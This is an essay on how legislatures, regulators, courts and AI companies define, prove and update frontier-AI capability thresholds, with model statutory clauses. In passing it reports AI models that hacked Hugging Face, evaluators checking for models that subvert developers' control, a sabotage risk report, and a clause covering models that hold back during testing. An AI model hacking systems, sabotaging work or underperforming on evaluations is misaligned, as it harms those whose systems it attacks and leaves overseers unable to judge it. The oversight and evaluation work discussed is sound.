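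Although the finding was preliminary, OpenAI responded by pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools. By August 18, it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the July incident, and was holding back its largest planned training run.

OpenAI announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had put at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark. Because the model might have seen that material in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system.

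OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra had met. Its summary of the finding resembled the first condition but left out "of all severity levels" and replaced "critical systems" with "well-protected systems". OpenAI also did not say how many systems count as "many". It had in effect chosen a looser reading than the one Johnson feared, without changing the framework or publicly applying that reading to the July models.

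The date of the crossing depends on the standard of proof. If "cannot rule out" is enough, Astra crossed the threshold on August 7. If the company has to show that the model has the capability, Astra crossed it on September 1. Requiring a strong safety argument would not have kept Astra off the market after September 1 if OpenAI's argument was sound, because the company announced that day that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on August 28.

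A false alarm would have hurt users as well as OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

A law could prevent a repeat of July's silence by requiring a developer to publish a finding on each relevant threshold within 30 days of a serious incident. In the finding, the developer would have to apply every condition of the threshold to the models involved and state how it interprets any disputed words. It could still interpret those words in its own favor, but it would have to use the same interpretation for the next model or explain the change.

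### Anthropic's retreat from rule-outs

Anthropic's older policy relied on ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold, and a model that crossed one triggered stronger safeguards. Ruling out the threshold for automated research had come to depend on subjective assessments, so Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage on February 10, 2026.

Two weeks later, a new version of the policy made such reports its main instrument. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must describe the evidence, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic kept some thresholds, including the one for automated research, but crossing them now triggers fewer binding duties.

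*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives one reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring a threshold crossed could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A company that can report a rising risk without stopping work has less reason to deny it.

Risk Reports can also record changes that a yes-or-no threshold would miss. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August. It kept its assessment of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence. Outsiders can examine the reasoning as well as the result. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the first sabotage report, then received a revised version on March 3 and expected the public version to be updated to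 match.

The main loss is that a report doesn't require Anthropic to do much. The company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, although Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause had always made that commitment conditional. It also dropped the duty to make an affirmative safety case at the lower threshold for automated research. An outsider could once argue that a model had crossed a threshold and that Anthropic therefore had to apply specific safeguards. If Anthropic now calls a risk "low" and the outsider thinks it is moderate, the policy doesn't specify what Anthropic should do differently.

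The old thresholds may have been less binding in practice than they looked. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, any leading company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result, and that companies will act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If that is right, the companies already treat exact thresholds as loose standards.

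California could enforce some parts of a system based on risk reports. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A court could compare a published report with the company's private evidence, but that exception would probably protect a close judgment call. Suing Anthropic for breaking its own policy would be harder, because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with SB 53.

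### Who makes the finding

| Decider | Access to evidence | Main weakness | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | A finding may cost it money | Can stop its own work |
| A paid auditor | What the contract or law provides | Wants the client to hire it again | Publishes or reports an opinion |
| An embedded evaluator | Much of what staff can see | The company can usually end the arrangement | Publishes an opinion |
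| An agency | What the law lets it demand | May lack expert staff | Can impose duties or fines |
| A court | What the parties obtain and present | Usually decides long after the event | Can order a company to act or pay |

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing it, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, which makes it harder to hide a weak argument from staff.

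The policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model above the automated research threshold, though the trust can also request a review. Anthropic based its November finding on what it expected from future models, so someone reading the policy narrowly could argue that no current model is above the threshold and no review is required yet.

#### Paid auditors

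Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that no standards for this work exist yet.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why it matters who pays an auditor. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a trial that assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and checked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. AI audits involve more judgment than measuring pollution does, which gives an auditor more room to please a client.

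Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Auditors could check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or they could decide whether the results show that a model has crossed a threshold. The first task is much easier to standardize. If a legislature wants auditors to do the second, it has to give them a standard of proof. Otherwise, two honest auditors may reach opposite findings from the same interval, such as 8.5 to 55 hours.

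#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only the finished model come too late. The problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of employees, but the terms that followed differ considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) covers a METR team, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of four arrangements at OpenAI.

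| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | What OpenAI agrees to for each stage |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free discussion only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
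| Right to comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they are justified | Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |

Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that it declined. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors, but it also gives the company influence over which testimony the public hears.

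Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx told NPR that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

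OpenAI decides whether a model is High or Critical. The four assessors could inform that decision with their findings, but none has the job of making it. Apollo is looking for signs that models subvert their developers' control, and METR is examining misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

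Control over publication was contentious from the start. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. For METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information, which is why so much of the key evidence is missing. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what it could not discuss. The narrower redaction categories announced in October might allow more of the evidence to be published, depending on how much technical information they cover.

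METR took no payment for that assessment, although Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) still considers METR too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for financial auditors and says that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

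Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Although the examiners' reports are usually confidential, this matters less because they work for a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish its findings, so each redaction weakens its influence.

#### Agencies and courts

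An agency can demand evidence from a company without negotiating for it, and its finding can bind the company. The European Commission already has both powers over the most capable general-purpose models. An agency can also read confidential evidence, so protecting trade secrets doesn't have to weaken the finding. Its main difficulty is hiring people who can judge the evidence, since the companies can usually pay them more. The next chapter covers how an agency may revise the definition.

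Courts usually make the final decision on what a definition means. Since 2024, US federal courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to an agency's reading, but they still give considerable weight to its findings of fact. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's Critical level, a judge would therefore decide whether "all severity levels" means every level, while an agency's finding about what the model can do would be hard to overturn. A court may take years to decide, and the model may be obsolete by then. That delay matters less for penalties and damages than for deciding whether to release a model.

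For the draft definition of automated AI research, the developer should bear the burden of proof, because it has nearly all the evidence. But it shouldn't also judge whether it has met that burden:

> If there is credible evidence that a model or developer meets this definition, the duties to prepare safeguards and admit evaluators apply. They continue until an evaluator with access to all relevant records finds that the model or developer probably does not meet the definition. The regulator chooses and pays this evaluator.

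Requiring "credible evidence" prevents a rumor from triggering the duties, and the word "probably" lets a developer avoid them without meeting an impossible standard of proof. The clause requires only preparation and access because a developer may have to wait months for an evaluator, and a halt that long would be hard to justify on weak evidence.

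## Where the definition is written and how it is changed

Evaluators and judges have to apply the definition in force on the day, even if AI has moved on since someone wrote it. How soon anyone can revise it depends on the kind of document it is in:

| Document | Time it takes to change | How someone can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Months at best, often years | In the US, mainly by arguing that it violates the constitution |
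| US agency rule | Six months to over four years | By arguing that the agency lacked the power, reasoned badly or skipped a required step |
| EU delegated act | Time for drafting, then usually three to six months for objections | Parliament or the Council can block it, and the EU's courts can annul it |
| EU code of practice | The first took about nine months to write | A developer can decline to sign and show compliance another way |
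| Technical standard | Often several years | Inside the body that wrote it, or in court if a law makes it binding |
| Company framework | Days | In court if a law makes the company follow it, otherwise mainly by public criticism |

The quickest way to change a definition is through a company's own policy, which also gives outsiders the least say. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and needed no outsider's approval for any of them.

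### What delay costs

To make a rule, a US agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them, publishes the final text and waits at least 30 days before applying it. A White House review adds several months for rules with large economic effects. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites agencies' own estimates of the average time, which are 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration.

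Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, and an agency wants to examine any model that gets well ahead of the field. It proposes a threshold of 80 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best model will have passed the threshold before any of these procedures ends:

| Time from proposal to effect | Growth in the horizon | Best model's horizon by then |
|---|---|---|
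| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 127 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 403 hours |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 1,280 hours |

After a year, a threshold set at twice the best model's horizon is only a fifth of the new best model's horizon, so the agency has to examine ordinary models as well as exceptional ones. A compute threshold has the opposite problem, because dangerous models can fall below it. If an 80-hour horizon is dangerous in itself, the threshold doesn't go out of date, but developers can release models above it for a year before the duty begins.

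Congress can shorten the procedure by authorizing interim final rules, which let an agency apply a rule before taking comments. Agencies can also skip steps for "good cause". The Department of Agriculture relied on that exception for decades to issue weekly limits on sales of certain crops, because it couldn't predict markets and weather a month ahead. An AI regulator could make a similar argument, but courts read the exception narrowly, and if a developer challenged the rule, a judge who rejected the argument could set it aside.

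Another precaution is to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. The final version of California's SB 1047 required a state agency to set a new compute threshold by January 2027, and kept the threshold at 10^26 operations until it did. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost floor, however, because the bill fixed it in statute.

### How the supercomputer limits failed

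The United States repeatedly revised its export limits on supercomputers and still ended up with a measure that no longer worked. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limits, which officials set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 an exporter needed a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS. The limit rose to 1,500 in 1994 and, for countries such as China and Russia, stood at 190,000 by March 2002, a nearly thousandfold increase, or about one doubling a year. AI task horizons now double more than three times as fast.

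Congress slowed the revisions. After reports that Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories had obtained American computers, it required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries. To raise that figure, the president had to justify the change in a report to Congress and then wait six months. President Clinton gave notice in July 1999 that the figure would rise to 6,500. On February 1, 2000, the day the wait ended, the administration announced that it would have to rise again, to 12,500.

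Buyers could link many small computers into a powerful one, a larger problem that raising the number couldn't fix. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, called the system "ineffective" for this reason. A month later, Clinton supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but he left them in place because the statute required them. A panel of experts agreed on a new formula in 2004, and President George W. Bush adopted it in February 2006, more than five years after the audit. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that he had still not given Congress the full analysis the law required.

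AI thresholds could fail in the same way. A law that requires testing one model at a time may miss a hundred cheap models working as a team, however often officials revise the threshold number. Officials therefore need the power to change what is measured as well as the number. In the United States, whether they have that power depends on how Congress words the law that grants it.

### Why an agency needs an express power to define

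In 1992 Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for any "small electric motor" that met certain conditions. The statute based its definition on a 1987 publication by the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a trade group. The motor had to be a general-purpose type and have a two-digit frame number, which indicates the size of its housing. The department's 2010 rule covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. NEMA sued, pointing to tables in its publication that classed motors above 1 horsepower, and some weaker ones, as "medium". The department answered that the statute mentioned frame numbers but not horsepower, and that manufacturers listed 3-horsepower motors with two-digit frames as general-purpose in their catalogs.

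The appeals court upheld the rule in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011). Under the *Chevron* doctrine of the time, courts accepted the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if the court thought another reading was better. The manufacturers had until March 2015 to comply, 23 years after Congress passed the law.

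The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous term means. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the energy statute never expressly gave the department power to define "small electric motor", so the same rule would probably be harder to defend today.

A court may still give weight to an agency's interpretation of a statute, and the Supreme Court regarded interpretations as especially useful if they date from the time of the statute and have stayed the same since. An AI regulator would have to change its interpretation often to keep up with the technology, and courts would give it less weight each time.

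Congress can avoid this problem by adding a few words to the statute that tell the agency to define a term such as "automated AI research". The justices accepted that Congress can do this, and cited a nuclear safety law under which companies must report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If a developer challenges a definition made under such a power, the court decides only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that power and gave sound reasons.

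Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the hypothetical example of a regulator that has used a compute threshold for ten years when a new kind of system appears that is powerful but needs little compute. If the regulator adds a capability test, a court might find that a general power to set "technical conditions" doesn't clearly authorize this expansion.

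The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give away its power to legislate. In practice, Congress only has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only in 1935. Some lawyers expected the Court to adopt a stricter test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into the fund at issue in the case, which subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, among others. The statute describes the service as "an evolving level" that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets periodically, and the challengers argued that this let the FCC redefine it at will.

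The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. The FCC could change which services it funded, but the services still had to be essential, widely used and affordable, so Congress had set the policy and its boundaries. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, suggests that the justices kept the lenient test because *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine already dealt with their worries about delegation. If so, the wording of the power Congress gives an agency matters more than its breadth.

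A federal statute could meet all three tests with a provision like this:

> "Automated AI research" has the meaning that the Secretary of Commerce gives it by regulation. The definition must cover AI systems that could speed up AI development beyond what people can oversee. The Secretary must review it every six months and may change the measure as well as the number.

The second sentence is vague, but it guides only the Secretary, and developers only have to follow the regulation. Its weakness is political, because the Secretary could choose a very high number and leave it there, and a court would rarely overrule a reasoned choice.

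Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definition, but even a narrow change requires an act of the legislature.

### Delegated acts in the EU

EU lawmakers can let the European Commission amend a law by delegated act, though only its "non-essential elements". Under Article 97 of the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months or revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

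The Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the thresholds and add to the benchmarks "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The Commission could therefore add a test of task length without new legislation. It couldn't rewrite Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, because its power under Article 97 doesn't extend to that definition.

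The power has made little difference so far, and the compute threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of July 27, 2026. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which summarizes an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass the threshold and that experts and national governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

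During the same period, the EU amended the AI Act itself, which is supposed to be the slow route. The Commission proposed the changes on November 19, 2025 (Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026), and Parliament adopted them in June 2026 (Raposo, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). Among other changes, the amending law rewrites the definition of a "safety component", because providers couldn't tell from the old one whether their systems qualified. Raposo considers the reform mostly cosmetic. It had a political deadline, because duties that industry wanted to postpone were about to begin, but the Commission faces no similar pressure to revisit the 10^25 threshold.

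A deadline in the law makes delay easier to challenge in court. An earlier EU law on biocides, which include disinfectants and some pesticides, required the Commission to adopt a delegated act by December 2013 defining which chemicals disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The definition still took until 2017. Article 51(3) has no deadline, so a government that sued over a missing update would first have to prove that the update had become "necessary".

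### When a company's own thresholds gain legal force

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a threshold that a company sets for itself can become legally binding. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get an outside review before releasing any model with a time horizon above 80 hours. If it then releases a model with a 90-hour horizon without that review, it breaks the law. Before SB 53, the state would have needed some other ground to sue, such as deceptive advertising.

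The developer can also change this piece of law almost at will, because it has 30 days to disclose a material change. For example, it could on Monday raise its threshold from 80 hours to 120, release the 90-hour model on Tuesday and tell the public a month later.

The companies responded by separating their voluntary commitments from their legal obligations. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to meet its obligations in California and the EU, and kept the older Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. The Frontier Governance Framework states that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

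The governance framework gives legal force to only some of the Preparedness Framework's definitions. Its top tier for cyberattacks closely follows the Critical threshold, including the phrase "of all severity levels". The experts who argued in July over whether the models that hacked Hugging Face had met that description were therefore also arguing about the wording of a legal compliance document. Critical status halts further development under the Preparedness Framework, but in the governance framework OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk OpenAI itself judges unacceptable. The governance framework's tiers don't include the test for a fivefold acceleration of AI progress.

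California could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts as OpenAI's framework under the law, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI would reply that it named only one of them as that framework.

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary." It explains in a footnote that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and that separate documents deal with statutory definitions such as the one in California's SB 53. An attack that killed 100 people would exceed SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but might fall well short of what Anthropic means by a catastrophe.

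There is a reasonable case for keeping such documents apart. If a company risks a fine for every ambitious promise, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Anthropic describes some of its safety goals as public targets that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments, and it might not publish them if a missed target were an offense. But the separation also leaves the most informative thresholds where the state has most trouble enforcing them. A modest remedy would let companies keep both documents and make them explain the difference:

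> If a developer has published a different threshold for the same capability elsewhere, its framework must state both thresholds and explain why they differ.

Someone still has to decide what counts as "the same capability". OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers and its self-improvement levels only partly overlap, so the company could argue that they cover different capabilities.

The states' definitions are converging, even though companies' definitions could drift apart. Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York dropped its cost floor and its coverage of distilled models in March 2026 to match California's wording, and that Illinois uses the same threshold. Developers benefit from having one definition to follow, but when it goes out of date, all three states are affected at once. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and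 Innovation develop and update a definition based on capability.

### Adopting a private body's benchmark

A regulator with few testers of its own might prefer to use an outside measure, such as METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a law covered any model with a time horizon above three hours "as METR publishes it", a private organization would have brought GPT-5 under the law in January 2026, when METR changed its tasks and its published estimate for the model rose above three hours as a result.

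American courts object to private lawmaking of this kind, particularly by interested parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set rules for their competitors. Four years later it accepted a revised scheme in which producers only made proposals that a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court applied the same distinction in *Consumers' Research*. A private company prepares the telephone fund's financial projections, but the FCC reviews and can revise them, so the final authority is public. An AI agency could treat METR's estimates in the same way if it had enough expertise to disagree with them.

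Updating a definition is a separate problem because, as Van Arsdale and Frazier explain, a federal regulation that adopts a private standard must name a particular version, and later versions don't apply automatically. In the motor case, NEMA had expanded its definition of a general-purpose motor by 2010 to include enclosed motors as well as open ones. An environmental group wanted the rule to cover both, but the Department of Energy considered itself bound by the 1987 edition. A regulation that named METR's Time Horizon 1.1 would be out of date much sooner, since within four months of its release that set became unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours.

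Congress has more freedom than an agency. It has defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a private reference work, including its future editions. It also made a private toy safety standard mandatory. A revised version of that standard becomes law after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds within 90 days that it doesn't improve safety. This is a good pattern for a benchmark, because the agency can veto a revision but doesn't have to act for the standard to be updated. The periods would have to be much shorter for AI, perhaps 30 days in all, which would give the agency little time to notice a bad revision.

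Which body writes the standard also matters. NEMA wrote the standard in the motor case and then went to court to argue for the narrower reading, which suited its members. If Congress adopted a benchmark from a trade group of AI developers, it should expect the group to argue for whichever reading suits its members.

### Public law and secret tests

People have to be able to read the law that binds them, but a regulator has to keep its current test tasks secret. If the regulator writes those tasks into its definition, it has to either reveal them or keep part of the law secret.

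EU judges faced a similar conflict over cigarettes. EU law limits the tar and nicotine that a cigarette may emit, as measured by methods that a private standards body sells. Dutch health groups argued that the measuring machine leaves holes in the filter open, while smokers cover them with their fingers and lips and so inhale much more tar and nicotine. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the unpublished methods bound manufacturers, who could get copies through national standards bodies, but did not bind the public. The ruling wouldn't help a regulator that hid its test tasks from the companies it regulates.

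Under US law, too, an agency generally can't enforce an unpublished rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. The agency also has to disclose the technical basis of a proposed rule so that people can comment on it. In 1973 a federal court sent pollution limits for cement plants back to the Environmental Protection Agency, partly because the agency had not disclosed in time how it ran the tests on which the limits were based.

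The conflict mostly disappears if the definition is public and the secret tasks are only evidence. In a driving test, for example, learners can read which skills the law requires, but they don't choose the route. If a law covers a model that "scores above 50% on the regulator's test", the secret tasks are part of the definition. They are only a sample if the law instead covers a model "able to complete at least half of the tasks of the kinds described in the annex", and a developer can then argue that the sample was unfair.

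To make that argument, someone on the developer's side has to see the tasks. *Detroit Edison v. NLRB*, a 1979 labor case, suggests a way to do it. Employees had failed an aptitude test for a promotion, and their union wanted the questions. The company feared leaks and offered to show them to a psychologist of the union's choice instead. The Supreme Court refused to make the company hand the questions directly to the union, because it considered the safeguards against leaks inadequate. The case didn't concern a government test, but its compromise would suit one:

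A result on unpublished tasks is evidence that a model meets the definition. A developer that disputes the result may choose an independent expert, bound to secrecy, to examine the tasks and the scoring.

A suitable expert would be hard to find. Few people can judge whether a set of AI research tasks is fair, many of them work for the developers or hope to, and an expert who has studied the tasks will still know them in their next job. The regulator would therefore have to retire any tasks it shows the expert, which makes each dispute expensive and gives a rich developer a reason to start several.

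## A worked clause that joins a broad standard to numbers

If a secret test result can be evidence of a capability without being part of the definition, so can any other number. Existing laws use three devices to attach numbers or details to a broad standard:

- Listed examples show what the standard means without limiting it to the items on the list. President Biden's 2023 order covered models that perform well at dangerous tasks, "such as" three that it described.
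- A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that follows from a stated fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. If someone properly posted a letter, for example, a court will usually presume that it arrived.
- A safe harbor protects anyone who meets certain conditions. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard gets a presumption that it has met the duties the standard covers.

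### The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 52*, sets out the procedure:

1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
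3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The provider's duties apply in the meantime.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII.
5. The provider of a model designated in this way can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

The number therefore determines who has to come forward and who bears the burden of proof, but not the outcome. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommends using compute to select models for closer examination, then using the results to choose the safeguards.

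Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and it performs no better than models from two years ago. The developer can rebut the presumption with benchmark results. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a well-guarded model still poses risks the provider has to manage. By late 2026 such a model was unexceptional. As the threshold gets older, more developers have good grounds for rebuttal, and the Commission has to decide each case.

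Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" without making clear how strong they must be. The EU's Digital Markets Act uses similar words. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper", with extra duties, if it is large enough and has enough users. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that its low turnover in the EU showed that it had little impact there. The General Court rejected this argument, according to a 2024 press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* explains that the judges set a high standard of proof but left room for companies to meet it. Samsung had already met it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*.

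ByteDance appealed, telling judges in May 2026 that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). A drafter can prevent much of this dispute by specifying the standard of proof, for example with the word "probably".

### A tax rule that presumes in both directions

In the United States, an owner who sells property pays tax on the gain, but an owner who contributes it to a partnership usually pays no tax then. Some owners therefore disguise a sale as a contribution followed by a payment from the partnership. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) gives an example in which a partner contributes property worth $4 million, whose cost for tax purposes is $1.2 million, and immediately receives $3 million in cash. If this counts as a sale of three quarters of the property,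 the taxable gain is $2.1 million ($3 million minus three quarters of $1.2 million).

The rule begins with a standard under which the transfers are a sale if the partner would not have received the money without handing over the property. If the payment comes later, it must also not depend on how the business does. Ten listed facts, such as the partner having a legal right to the money, help to prove a sale.

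The rule then adds a number to the standard by presuming a sale if the two transfers take place within two years of each other, unless the facts "clearly establish" otherwise. If they are more than two years apart, the law presumes there was no sale unless the facts clearly establish that there was one. A partner who waits 25 months is therefore in a better position, but not completely safe. Partners who claim that transfers within two years were not a sale generally have to disclose them, so officials know which transfers to examine.

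The law also has a safe harbor for ordinary business payments. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disguised sales of property by partnership to partner*, a partner entitled to 90% of the profits receives cash from the partnership. The law presumes that the payment is not part of a sale if it is no more than 90% of the partnership's operating cash flow.

Even with this much detail, two courts can reach opposite results on the same facts. Some Virginia funds took investors' money and gave them state tax credits for restoring historic buildings. The Tax Court found that there was no sale because the investors had taken a real business risk. An appeals court considered the risk very small or nonexistent and held that the presumption applied, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS Wins Historic Credit Fund Appeal* (2011). That ruling made a later dispute easier to decide,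 and the same court found it "highly instructive" there, according to Williams Mullen's *Fourth Circuit Affirms Tax Court Decision Holding Partnership Allocation*.

### Three clauses

The following clauses are illustrations. No legislature, agency or company has proposed them. Each defines "a model able to automate AI research", and the duties that follow are to prepare safeguards and admit evaluators. The first clause is only a standard:

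> A model can automate AI research if it can replace a leading AI developer's research staff at a reasonable cost, or greatly speed up its developer's AI progress.

The second relies only on numbers:

> A model can automate AI research if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the developer's score on the specified capability index rose at least twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to February 2025. The regulator measures the rise up to this model's release, starting from the best model the developer had released at least three months earlier.

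The third is mixed:

> 1. A model can automate AI research if, given only research goals, it can do the work that a leading AI developer's research staff did in 2024, at no more than five times the cost, including experiments. A model also qualifies if it makes its developer's AI progress at least twice as fast as it would be without AI. Research work includes choosing questions, running experiments and judging results.
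> 2. The regulator must presume that a model meets paragraph 1 if the best estimates show that at least two of these statements are true:
>    - (a) The model completes at least half of the regulator's AI research tasks that take an expert 40 hours or more.
>    - (b) The developer's score on the specified capability index has risen, over at least three months, at least twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to February 2025.
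>    - (c) In ordinary work, the model completes, without help, at least half of the research tasks staff give it that would take a person a day or more.
> 3. The regulator must presume that a model does not meet paragraph 1 if it scores lower, on both the capability index and the regulator's tasks, than a model the regulator has already cleared.
> 4. A developer must test a model before first using it for real work, inside or outside the company. The developer must use the regulator's listed techniques, and any others that a well-resourced user could apply, at three or more compute budgets. If there is credible evidence that the model held back, statement (a) counts as true and paragraph 3 does not apply.
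> 5. The regulator chooses and pays an evaluator to examine the developer's records, then decides whether the model meets paragraph 1. A developer rebuts the presumption in paragraph 2 by showing that the model probably does not meet paragraph 1. Safeguards are not a ground for rebuttal, and the duties apply until the regulator decides. If no presumption applies, the regulator must show that the model probably does meet paragraph 1.
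> 6. The regulator must review the measures and numbers in paragraph 2 by June 30, 2027, and every six months after that. The existing ones apply until the regulator changes them.

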